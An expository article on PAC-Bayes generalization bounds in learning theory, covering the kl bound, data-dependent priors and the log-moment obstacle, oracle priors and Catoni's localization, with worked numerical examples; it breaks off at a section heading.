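# PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors and the problem of the log-moment generating function

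## What a PAC-Bayes bound says

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a predictor built from examples will do on new ones. Each theorem gives an upper limit, computable from the training data alone, on a learned predictor's error on new data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. It means that the limit holds with high probability and up to some margin. "Bayes" refers to the prior and the posterior, two probability distributions whose names come from Bayesian statistics.

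Interest in these bounds has grown with deep learning, where older theory does badly. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, point out that bounds covering every possible setting of a large neural network's parameters are vacuous, meaning they guarantee only that the error rate is at most 100%. PAC-Bayes methods have produced non-vacuous bounds for such networks, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) ranks PAC-Bayes bounds among the most effective theoretical tools in this area.

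### Risk, and why training error understates it

Suppose a learner has a sample S of n examples, such as labeled images of digits, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A hypothesis h is a fixed rule for predicting labels, such as a neural network with fixed weights. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1; the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical risk L̂(h) is the average loss of h on the sample, and the risk L(h) is its average loss on fresh examples from D. The learner wants to know the risk but can compute only the empirical risk.

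If the learner picks a hypothesis h before looking at S, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1−δ. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about half a percentage point. But in practice the learner uses S to pick an h with low L̂(h), and that value is low partly by chance.

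With a finite list of M hypotheses, the fix is to add up the M chances of failure, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(M/δ). A million hypotheses then raise the margin only to 1.2 points. The learner can also split the allowance δ unevenly, giving hypothesis h a share P(h). These shares sum to one and are already a prior. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) starts from this version, in which ln M becomes ln(1/P(h)), so hypotheses that looked promising in advance get smaller margins than the rest.

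The scheme fails for a network with real-valued weights. The weights have a continuum of possible settings, so a smooth P gives each one probability zero, and ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. Alquier (2024) explains in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the solution is to consider distributions over hypotheses instead of single hypotheses. A divergence between two distributions then replaces ln M.

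### Randomized predictors, priors and posteriors

A randomized predictor is a distribution Q over hypotheses. For each new input, the user draws a fresh hypothesis h from Q and predicts with it. L(Q) and L̂(Q) denote the risk and empirical risk averaged over h drawn from Q. For a neural network, Q might be a distribution over weights, concentrated near the trained weights.

This restriction to randomized predictors matters because most people deploy a single deterministic network. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, partly addresses it for two-class problems. If the majority vote under Q misclassifies an input, then predictors carrying at least half of Q's weight misclassify it too, so the vote's risk is at most 2L(Q). Seeger considers this inequality not very tight in practice. With it, a 13% bound on the randomized predictor's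 risk becomes a 26% bound for the vote.

The prior P is a reference distribution over hypotheses that the learner fixes without using S. The posterior Q is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing S. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses belief about which hypothesis is true, and Bayes' rule determines the posterior from the prior and the data. PAC-Bayes requires neither. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) describe the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and leave the posterior unrestricted. One could train a network by ordinary gradient descent, take Q to be a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, and only then choose P, provided the choice doesn't depend on S.

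A PAC-Bayes guarantee also holds whether or not the prior is correct, as McAllester stresses. A poor prior only weakens the bound. Bayesian guarantees, by contrast, typically assume that the data came from something like the model.

### KL and kl

The measure of distance between Q and P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

with densities in place of probabilities when the hypotheses form a continuum. Take just two hypotheses, A and B, and a prior that gives each probability 1/2. Suppose that after training the learner's Q puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Then

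KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Putting all of the posterior on A would give a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the prior had put only 1/1000 on A, the same posterior would give ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, and if the prior had put nothing on A, the divergence would be infinite. The divergence is zero only when Q and P coincide. It is not symmetric, since exchanging Q and P in the first calculation gives 0.51. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that relabeling the hypotheses, by applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior, leaves the divergence and therefore the bound unchanged.

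A distribution over two outcomes is a coin, and the lower-case kl stands for the divergence between two coins with success probabilities a and b:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)).

The 0.37 above is therefore also kl(0.9‖0.5). In the bound, the two probabilities are error rates instead of coin biases, and kl measures how far the risk is from the empirical risk. It does this better than subtraction because observed error rates fluctuate less when the true rate is near zero, so the same gap is much less likely to arise by chance there. Error rates of 2% and 13% differ by 11 points, as do 45% and 56%, but kl is 0.079 for the first pair and 0.024 for the second.

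### The bound and its inversion

The version that most later work builds on carries the names of John Langford, Matthias Seeger and Andreas Maurer. Fix a prior P without using S, and fix δ between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The losses must lie between 0 and 1 and the examples must be independent. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer) proves this form of the bound for n ≥ 8, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) cites later numerical checks that extend it to every n.

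On a good draw of S, the inequality holds for every posterior Q simultaneously, so the learner can look at the data, try a thousand posteriors, and keep the one with the best guarantee without any further correction. Many methods train Q by minimizing the bound directly.

Maurer interprets the KL(Q‖P) on the right-hand side as the information gained in specializing from P to Q, which normally comes from the sample. Dividing by n gives the information per training example. The other term in the numerator changes little. For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 it is ln(9,798) ≈ 9.2, and lowering the failure probability δ to one in a million adds only about 11.

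L(Q) appears inside kl, so its numerical upper bound is the largest b with kl(L̂(Q)‖b) ≤ B, where B is the right-hand side. As b increases above L̂(Q), kl(L̂(Q)‖b) increases from zero without limit, so it equals B at exactly one point, which bisection or Newton's method finds in a few steps.

The training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 images. If the empirical risk is 2%, δ = 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) = 5,000, then B = 5,009.2/60,000 ≈ 0.083. The bound on the risk is the largest b for which kl(0.02‖b) is at most B. This divergence is 0.079 at b = 0.13 and 0.084 at b = 0.135, and it reaches B at about b = 0.134. So with 95% confidence, the risk of the randomized predictor is at most about 13%.

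The table repeats the calculation for a KL 100 times smaller and one 100 times larger. Its last column uses a looser form of the bound, L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(B/2), which follows from Pinsker's inequality, 2(a−b)² ≤ kl(a‖b).

| KL(Q‖P) | B | Limit on risk, inverting kl | Limit on risk, square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00099 | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.083 | 13.4% | 22.4% |
| 500,000 | 8.3 | 99.98% | 206% |

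The sample, the training error and the confidence are the same in all three rows. Only the distance from prior to posterior changes, and it takes the guarantee from nearly perfect to worthless. The last row is not strictly vacuous, because inverting kl never yields a number above 100%, but it is useless in practice. The bound stops being useful well before that row. At a KL of about 35,700 the limit reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing on a balanced two-class problem.

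Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues complain that the kl form is hard to interpret and hard to minimize, because it gives no explicit formula for the risk. Several explicit relaxations exist. One that Rivasplata and colleagues quote is

L(Q) ≤ (√(L̂(Q) + B/2) + √(B/2))²,

which gives 2.7% in the first row of the table, practically the exact answer, but 20.5% in the second. In one special case no relaxation is needed. When the empirical risk is zero, kl(0‖b) is just −ln(1−b), and the limit is 1 − e^(−B), roughly B itself. A KL of 5,000 then gives 8.0%. Modern networks often do reach zero training error, and then the KL term makes up almost the whole of the bound.

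### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) opened this line of work with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds proper over the next two years. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) described the aim as letting a prior encode information about the expected setting while keeping a guarantee for every data distribution. His bounds had the square-root form, which Langford and Seeger replaced with kl in 2001. Seeger (2002) gave a much simpler proof, with the term ln((n+1)/δ). Maurer (2004) reduced this term to the current ln(2√n/δ) and called the improvement "not spectacular". The change is small in the MNIST-sized case, where the term falls from 14.0 to 9.2 and the KL is 5,000. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, rebuilt the theory with tools from statistical mechanics and gave an alternative bound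 of comparable tightness, with a free parameter that the user has to set before seeing the data.

### A prior fixed in advance

None of these refinements changes the KL term, which largely determines whether the bound is useful. Choosing P close to Q makes this term small, but the theorem requires P to be chosen without looking at S. An example shows why this requirement matters. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and h is a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and answers 0 for any other image. If the images never repeat, h has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of 50%. If the learner could set both Q and P to the distribution that always picks h, then KL(Q‖P) would be 0, B would be 9.2/60,000, and the formula would give a risk bound below 0.02%.

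P therefore has to be chosen before the data is seen, which means guessing where, among all the weight settings of a large network, training will end up. Rivasplata and colleagues call a prior of this kind "a wild guess", and *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) reports that bounds with data-independent priors tend to be vacuous in practice. Catoni had already identified the prior that is best on average over samples, which is the average of the posteriors the learner would produce across all the samples it might have received. Computing that average requires knowing D, and if D were known, no bound would be needed. The only available information about D is in the sample, so the question is how much of the sample a prior can use before the guarantee fails, or before keeping the guarantee loosens the bound more than the better prior tightens it.

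## Why the proof needs a prior chosen without the sample

The lookup table shows that a prior chosen to match the sample can produce a false guarantee. The proof relies on the prior being independent of the sample in only one step, and that step determines how much of the sample a prior may safely use. Every other step is valid for any prior, including a prior P_S computed from the data used to train the posterior.

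The argument uses a gap measure F(h,S), which can be any function that compares the risk of a hypothesis h with its empirical risk on the sample S. The bound in the previous section uses F(h,S) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). Below, E_Q and E_P are averages over hypotheses drawn from Q and P, and E_S is the average over samples drawn from D.

### From the posterior to the prior

The learner wants to limit the average of F under Q, but Q depends on the sample. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the difficulty as one of bias. If someone draws a hypothesis without regard to the data, its empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of its risk. A trained hypothesis loses this property, because the learner picked it using the same data. The way around the bias is a change of measure, an inequality that replaces an average under one distribution by an average under another,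 plus a correction for the distance between them. PAC-Bayes proofs use the version due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

E_Q F(h,S) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P e^F(h,S).

KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), so subtracting it from E_Q[F] leaves the average under Q of ln(e^F · P(h)/Q(h)). By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so this is at most ln E_Q[e^F · P(h)/Q(h)]. Averaging under Q multiplies each term by Q(h), which cancels the Q(h) in the denominator and leaves ln E_P[e^F].

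In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the prior gave A and B probability 1/2 each, the posterior gave them 0.9 and 0.1, and the KL was 0.368. Suppose F is 3 for A and 0 for B. The posterior average of F is 2.70, and the right-hand side is 0.368 + ln((e³ + 1)/2) ≈ 2.72. Alquier shows that the two sides are equal when Q weights each hypothesis in proportion to P(h)e^F, which here puts about 95% on A, so this step has no slack for the worst posterior. The exponential is needed because Q may concentrate on hypotheses that are rare under P but have a large gap, and a plain average under P would give them little weight.

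Up to this point, the data set is fixed and only the draw of h is random, so P can be any distribution, including P_S.

### From one sample to nearly all samples

The term E_P e^F still contains the unknown risk L(h), so the learner can't compute it. But it is nonnegative and varies from sample to sample, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it exceeds 20 times its average on at most 5% of samples. Taking logarithms turns the factor 1/δ into an added ln(1/δ), about 3.0 in this case. In the 2004 note that gave the bound its current form, Maurer singles out Markov's inequality as the loosest step in the proof.

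Markov's inequality requires only that the quantity be nonnegative. If the prior itself changes with the sample, E_h∼P_S e^F(h,S) is still a nonnegative number for each S, and the inequality applies as before. Putting the two steps together gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

E_Q F(h,S) ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln E_S E_h∼P_S e^F(h,S) + ln(1/δ).

Rivasplata and colleagues stated this inequality for data-dependent priors in 2020, and as far as they knew it was new. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* gives the same three terms for a prior fixed in advance. The middle term, the log-moment, is a single number determined by D, n, F and the rule that computes the prior from a sample. It doesn't depend on the posterior or on the sample the learner received.

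One step remains, because the left-hand side is an average of gaps and the learner wants the gap between averages, L̂(Q) and L(Q). The function kl is convex in its two arguments together, so the kl of two averages is at most the average of the kl values. Take two equally likely hypotheses, one with an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 10%, the other with 20% and 30%. Their kl values average 0.066, while the kl between the average rates, 10% and 20%, is 0.037. Convexity is a property of the function kl, and the prior plays no part in it. Dividing by n gives

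kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S) + log-moment + ln(1/δ)] / n.

This is a correct theorem for every data-dependent prior. It is also useless until someone finds an upper limit on the log-moment.

### One learning rule or every posterior

The inequality has two versions that are easy to confuse. Rivasplata and colleagues fix a learning rule, which maps each possible sample S to a posterior Q_S, and prove that the inequality holds for the rule's output with probability at least 1−δ over samples. The samples on which it fails may differ from one rule to another. Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, proves that with probability at least 1−δ the inequality holds for every Q simultaneously. This proof first changes measure for an arbitrary Q and then applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that does not depend on Q, so the same set of excluded samples works for all posteriors.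 *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) follows the same order for a fixed prior.

The version for a fixed rule implies the version for every Q. Maurer's 2004 note proves the bound for an arbitrary rule and then applies it to the worst one, which we can take to be the rule that returns a posterior violating the bound whenever one exists. If this rule fails on at most 5% of samples, no posterior violates the bound on the other 95%. Rivasplata and colleagues still prefer to state the result for a fixed rule, because that makes the posterior's dependence on the data explicit. The version for every Q is more convenient for someone training a network, because they can try many posteriors on the same sample.

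The rule that turns the sample S into a prior P_S must be fixed before the learner sees S, because the log-moment averages over all the samples that might have occurred and so depends on the prior that each would have led to. If the learner inspects S and then improvises a prior, the log-moment is undefined and the inequality cannot be applied.

A fixed learning rule is also necessary when the user draws one hypothesis h from Q_S and keeps it, instead of drawing a new one for each prediction. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draws of both S and h, the gap F(h,S) is at most ln(Q_S(h)/P_S(h)) + log-moment + ln(1/δ). If the prior rule and the learning rule are the same, the first term is zero, and the log-moment alone measures how badly the learner can overfit. This is Maurer's main reason for studying it in the 2024 paper.

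### Swapping the averages

When the prior is a fixed distribution P, the log-moment is easy to handle. The probability of drawing a particular sample together with a particular hypothesis is the product of two separate probabilities, so the order of averaging makes no difference (Fubini's theorem):

E_S E_P e^F(h,S) = E_P E_S e^F(h,S).

On the right, the inner average fixes a hypothesis h and averages over samples drawn independently of it. For a loss of 0 or 1, the losses of h on n examples are n independent flips of a coin with bias L(h), a standard case in probability textbooks. Any upper bound on the inner average that is the same for every h also bounds the outer average, whatever P is.

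Take F = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)) for a positive number λ chosen in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the inner average to e^(λ²/8n), so the log-moment is at most λ²/8n. Dividing the general inequality by λ gives one of Catoni's early bounds,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/8n + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ.

For F = n·kl, the calculation is longer but worth following, because it shows what later goes wrong. Suppose h errs with probability p and makes k errors on n examples. Then

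e^(n·kl(k/n‖p)) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / [p^k (1−p)^(n−k)].

The probability of exactly k errors is C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient. Multiplying it by e^(n·kl(k/n‖p)) cancels every p, so the inner average becomes the sum over k of C(n,k)(k/n)^k(1−k/n)^(n−k), which is the same for every hypothesis. Each of the n+1 terms is a probability, so the sum is at most n+1, which gives the ln((n+1)/δ) in Seeger's version of the bound. Maurer uses Stirling's formula to estimate the terms more closely and bounds the sum by 2√n for n ≥ 8. A convexity argument extends the result from losses of 0 or 1 to losses anywhere in [0,1].

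The exponential can be enormous for an unlucky sample. If the labels are fair coin flips and h happens to predict all n correctly, e^(n·kl) is 2^n. But such a sample has probability 2^(−n), so it contributes only 1 to the average. The average is at most 2√n because large gaps are rare in proportion to the size of their exponentials.

Rivasplata and colleagues point out that different choices of F lead to the familiar bounds. The table lists the log-moment for each choice when the prior is fixed and the losses lie between 0 and 1. In the last row, c is a positive constant chosen in advance.

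| Gap measure F | Log-moment with a fixed prior | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| λ(L − L̂) | at most λ²/8n | Catoni's early bound |
| 2n(L − L̂)² | at most ln(2√n) | McAllester's square-root form |
| n·kl(L̂‖L) | at most ln(2√n) | Langford, Seeger and Maurer |
| −n ln(1 − L(1 − e^(−c))) − cnL̂ | at most 0 | Catoni's 2007 bound |

For losses of 0 or 1, the inner average for Catoni's 2007 choice is exactly 1. The other rows leave a remainder, though it isn't obvious that they must. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, compare the kl bound with the older bound for a countable list of hypotheses, which gives each hypothesis h a share P(h) of the allowance δ. When the posterior is a single hypothesis, the two bounds differ only by the term ln(2√n), which is 4.1 at n = 1,000. Maurer had shown that the kl bound's inner average is at least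 √n for losses of 0 or 1, so a sharper estimate of that average can't remove the term. For a uniform prior on a finite list, Guan, Farokhi and Zhu remove it by replacing the KL-based change of measure with one based on other divergences.

When the prior P_S depends on the sample, the probability of drawing S and h together is the probability of S times P_S(h). The terms can still be summed in either order, but for a fixed h, each sample is now weighted by P_S(h) as well as by its own probability. If the prior favors hypotheses with low training error, the extra weight goes to samples on which the training error of h is below its true error L(h). Under this weighting, the errors of h are no longer distributed like n independent flips of a coin with bias L(h), so Hoeffding's and Maurer's inequalities do not apply.

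The smallest possible case has one training example, whose label is a fair coin flip, and two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". Each has a risk of 1/2. With F = 2(L − L̂), the values of e^F are:

| | Label is 0 | Label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Always 0" | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| "Always 1" | 0.37 | 2.72 |

Each row averages 1.54, so every fixed prior gives a moment of 1.54, however it divides its weight between the rows. This is within Hoeffding's limit of e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65. If the prior is chosen after seeing the label and puts all its weight on the matching hypothesis, only the diagonal entries contribute. The moment is then 2.72, which exceeds Hoeffding's limit.

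The prior must be independent of the sample used to evaluate the empirical risk L̂, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states. A prior trained on other data satisfies this. Guan and colleagues describe the requirement as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner sends the prior to the verifier before the verifier draws the sample and hands it over for training, so the prior cannot depend on that sample.

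### A prior that memorizes the sample

The lookup table from the previous section shows how large the log-moment can get. Let both P_S and Q put all their probability on the table that stores the sample S, so KL(Q‖P_S) = 0. With coin-flip labels, the table's empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1/2.

The gap is now n·kl(0‖1/2) = n ln 2 for every sample, so the average of its exponential is 2^n and the log-moment is n ln 2. A fixed hypothesis agrees with all n coin flips with probability 2^(−n), which offsets the factor of 2^n in the average, but here perfect agreement is certain and the factor remains.

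With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the general inequality gives

kl(0‖L(Q)) ≤ [0 + 693.1 + 3.0] / 1,000 ≈ 0.696.

The risk is therefore at most 1 − e^(−0.696), or 50.1%. This bound is correct and almost exact, since the predictor does no better than chance. If we overlook the prior's dependence on S and use ln(2√n) ≈ 4.1 for the log-moment, the right-hand side becomes 0.0071, and we wrongly conclude that the risk is at most 0.7%.

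A prior fixed in advance would have put the same cost in the KL term. To see this, suppose the inputs come from a finite list, so long that the chance of a repeat in the sample is negligible, and let the hypotheses be all possible ways of labeling the list. The labels are still coin flips, so every hypothesis has a risk of 1/2. Let Q be uniform over the labelings that agree with all n training labels. If P is uniform over all labelings, Q is 2^n times as dense as P wherever it has any weight, and KL(Q‖P) = n ln 2. Now let the prior look at the first m training labels and spread itself evenly over the labelings that agree with those. This takes m ln 2 off the KL. The log-moment, by the same binomial calculation as before, is at least m ln 2 and at most m ln 2 + ln(2√n). For n = 1,000:

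| Labels the prior has seen | KL(Q‖P_S) | Log-moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 693.1 | between 0 and 4.1 |
| 500 | 346.6 | between 346.6 and 350.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 693.1 |

The total stays the same to within 4.1. Whatever the prior saves in KL by memorizing labels returns in the log-moment.

Part of this holds for every learning problem. Averaging the change-of-measure inequality over samples, and applying Jensen's inequality once more, shows that

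average KL(Q_S‖P_S) + log-moment ≥ average of F under Q_S.

No prior can make the sum of the two terms smaller than the learner's actual gap. Coin-flip labels are the worst case because the actual gap is n ln 2, as large as the KL for the fixed prior, so no other prior can bring the sum below that KL.

In useful problems, a better prior could make the KL much smaller, provided that its log-moment stays small. In the MNIST-sized example, the empirical risk was 2%, the KL was 5,000 and the bound was 13%. If the hypotheses drawn from Q have a true risk of 2.5%, then F is 60,000 × kl(0.02‖0.025), or about 33, far below the KL.

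Rivasplata and colleagues stress that bounding the log-moment is the only technical step a data-dependent prior adds, and Maurer's 2024 paper calls it the "principal technical obstacle". Both papers bound it for particular priors that change little when one training example changes. Differential privacy is another way to bound it.

### Unbounded losses and dependent data

PAC-Bayes theorems usually also assume that the losses are bounded and the examples are independent. Like the condition on the prior, these assumptions are used only to bound the log-moment. The change of measure and Markov's inequality don't need them, so the general inequality holds without them. But dropping either assumption raises a different problem from using a data-dependent prior, and solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

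A fixed prior still allows the averages to be swapped when the loss is unbounded, but the next step, Hoeffding's inequality, requires an upper bound on the loss. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) assumes a separate bound K(h) for each hypothesis h, which is reasonable in regression when the inputs are bounded. The inner average is then at most e^(λ²K(h)²/8n). Because this limit depends on h, its average over the prior must be bounded separately. That average can be infinite if the prior puts too much probability on hypotheses with large K(h), such as linear predictors with very large weights.

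When the loss is bounded, the log-moment is finite even if the prior depends on the data. With F = λ(L − L̂) and losses between 0 and 1, it is at most λ. But after division by λ, this limit adds 1 to the bound on the risk, which makes the bound vacuous.

The swap also remains valid when the examples are dependent. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) treats the nodes of a graph, which influence one another and need not share a distribution. The change of measure again reduces the problem to an average under a data-independent prior, but bounding that average requires a concentration inequality that allows for dependence. In the extreme case where all n training examples are copies of a single draw, the best general upper bound on the log-moment for F = λ(L − L̂) is λ²/8 instead of λ²/(8n). The PAC-Bayes bound then stops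 improving with n because the sample holds only one example's worth of information, even though the prior is still independent of it.

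## The KL term and priors that depend on the data distribution

To keep the KL small, the prior must in effect predict the posterior, as Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) put it in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. For neural networks, both distributions are usually Gaussians over the weights, which makes it easy to calculate how much a poor prediction increases the KL.

### The cost of a distant prior

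Let the posterior be a Gaussian centered on the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ for every weight, and let the prior be a Gaussian of the same width centered on w₀. At a point v, the log of the density ratio is (‖v−w₀‖² − ‖v−w‖²)/(2σ²). If there are d weights, a draw from the posterior lies at an average squared distance of dσ² from w and ‖w−w₀‖² + dσ² from w₀. The dσ² cancels, which leaves

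KL(Q‖P) = ‖w−w₀‖² / (2σ²).

Suppose a hypothetical network has a million weights, σ = 0.01, and a prior centered on the initial weights. If training moves each weight by 0.01, the total distance is 10 and the KL is 500,000, which gave a risk bound of 99.98% in the earlier MNIST-sized example. Centering the prior at distance 1 from the trained weights would reduce the KL to 5,000 and the bound to 13.4%. At distance 0.1, the KL would be 50 and the bound 2.7%.

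Adjusting the widths doesn't solve the problem. With σ = 0.1 for both distributions, the KL falls to 5,000 even when the prior is centered at the initial weights, but each draw from the posterior then displaces the weights by about 100, ten times as far as training moved them, which would probably greatly increase the training error. Widening only the prior, so that it has width σ and the posterior has width s, adds (d/2)[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)] to the KL, by the general formula Alquier uses in his tutorial. The best prior width in this example is about 0.014, which gives a KL of about 347,000 and a limit on the risk that is still above 99%.

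A guarantee for a single deterministic network is even harder to obtain, because it requires a posterior concentrated tightly around w, and halving σ quadruples the KL. Dziugaite and colleagues connect this with the failure of most attempts to turn bounds for randomized networks into non-vacuous bounds for deterministic ones.

The choice of w₀ already mattered in 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. According to Alquier, they drew w₀ at random, as practitioners do when initializing training, because zero was a poor choice. Their error bounds on MNIST were between 16% and 22%, while the actual error was around 3%.

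### Why the prior may depend on D

Dziugaite and Roy (2018) point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may depend on the distribution D, as long as it doesn't depend on the sample. The theorem therefore allows us to use D to choose a better w₀.

The proof still holds when the prior depends on the data distribution D. The learner doesn't know D, but D is fixed, so a prior computed from it is the same for every possible sample. We can therefore still swap the averages over samples and hypotheses, and the log-moment remains at most ln(2√n). If the labels are coin flips, D determines their probabilities but not their outcomes in the sample, so a prior computed from D does not make the KL term small for a learner that memorizes those outcomes.

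The theorem holds even if nobody can write down the prior. But to compute the bound, the learner needs an upper limit on KL(Q‖P) that uses only known quantities.

### The oracle prior

If D were known, which prior would be best? Fix a learning rule that turns each sample S into a posterior Q(S), and let W be a hypothesis drawn from Q(S). Define

P* = E_S[Q(S)],

the average posterior over all samples. P*(h) is the probability that the learner ends up with h, calculated before anyone draws the sample. For any other prior P,

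ln(Q(S)(h)/P(h)) = ln(Q(S)(h)/P*(h)) + ln(P*(h)/P(h)).

Now average over samples and over h drawn from Q(S). The ratio P*(h)/P(h) doesn't involve S, so its logarithm averages to KL(P*‖P). The average of ln(Q(S)(h)/P*(h)) is the mutual information I(W;S), a standard measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. Hence

E_S KL(Q(S)‖P) = I(W;S) + KL(P*‖P).

The prior appears only in KL(P*‖P), which is zero when P = P* and positive otherwise. So P* minimizes the average KL, and the minimum is I(W;S).

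Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior and credit John Langford and Avrim Blum (2003) with first choosing the prior to minimize the expected value of the bound. Langford and Blum studied learners with zero training error, where the bound is linear in the KL. Catoni stated the same identity in 2007. Alquier argues that the machine learning community overlooked this part of Catoni's work and later rediscovered it as "mutual information bounds". In one such bound, for losses between 0 and 1, the average gap between risk and empirical risk is at most √(I(W;S)/2n).

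In the earlier example with hypotheses A and B, suppose the learner puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B for 80% of samples, and does the reverse for the other 20%. With a uniform prior, the KL term is 0.368 on every sample. The oracle prior puts 0.74 on A and reduces the average KL term to 0.248. The difference of 0.120 equals KL(P*‖P). The oracle prior is best only on average, since on the 20% of samples that favor B its KL term is 0.92, far larger than the uniform prior's.

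For some learners, even the oracle prior doesn't reduce the KL. In the earlier example with coin-flip labels, the posterior was uniform over all labelings that agree with the sample. Averaged over samples, this posterior is uniform over all labelings, so the oracle prior is the uniform prior that the learner could have chosen anyway, and the KL stays at n ln 2. A distribution-dependent prior removes the part of the KL that comes from features the posteriors share across samples, such as a large shift away from initialization, but not the part that comes from what the learner takes from one particular sample.

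P* is optimal for bounds that are linear in the KL term, such as Catoni's, but for the kl form it only minimizes an upper bound on the expected bound. Its optimality also assumes that the whole sample is used to compute the empirical risk. Dziugaite and colleagues show that an oracle prior that depends on part of the sample can give a tighter bound.

### Catoni's localized prior

Since D is unknown, P* can't be computed. Catoni replaced it with a simpler distribution that also depends on D, then used data to bound the KL to that distribution.

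The method uses Gibbs distributions built from a base distribution π over hypotheses and an inverse temperature β, both fixed before seeing the data. Q_β weights each hypothesis h in proportion to π(h)e^(−βL̂(h)), and P_β weights it in proportion to π(h)e^(−βL(h)). At β = 100, one extra percentage point of error multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−1), or 0.37. At β = 1,000, it multiplies the weight by e^(−10), or 0.00005. The learner can sample from Q_β, at least approximately. P_β is a valid prior because it does not depend on the sample, but the learner cannot compute it because the true risk L is unknown.

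The posterior Q_λ minimizes Catoni's linear bound with parameter λ, and the oracle prior for Q_λ is its average over samples. Catoni guessed that P_β would approximate this average for some β below λ, because averaging distributions gives a less concentrated one. He called the technique localization because P_β concentrates near the hypotheses with low risk.

Let Z(L) be the average of e^(−βL(h)) under π, and Z(L̂) the same with the empirical risk. Writing out the densities gives, for every posterior Q,

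KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖Q_β) + β[L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + ln Z(L) − ln Z(L̂).

The learner knows KL(Q‖Q_β). The function ln Z is convex, and L̂ averages to L over samples, so Jensen's inequality makes ln Z(L) − ln Z(L̂) at most zero on average. What remains is β[L(Q) − L̂(Q)], the very gap that the bound is meant to limit. This looks circular, but the gap can simply move to the other side of the inequality. Using the early linear bound with λ = 2β, half of the gap cancels, and averaged over samples

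L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖Q_β)/β + β/(2n).

If the learner uses Q_β, the KL term is zero. With n = 10,000 and β = 100, the risk then exceeds the training error on average by at most half a percentage point.

Catoni also proved a version that holds with high probability, after slightly distorting the risk in the exponent of the prior. For β below 0.48n, with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖Q_β) + 2 ln(1/δ)] / (n[2 − e^(β/n) − e^(−2β/n)]).

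In this formula, Q_β appears in the place of the prior, although it depends on the sample. The prior used in the proof is defined by the true risk. Replacing it with Q_β loosens the bound through a smaller denominator, which falls further below β as β/n grows.

Alquier shows that localization also removes a factor of ln n from the provable learning rate for models of finite dimension, but knows of no application to neural networks. Catoni expected localized bounds to be better in practice only when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the model, and advised practitioners to try the simplest bounds first.

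### The bound of Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor

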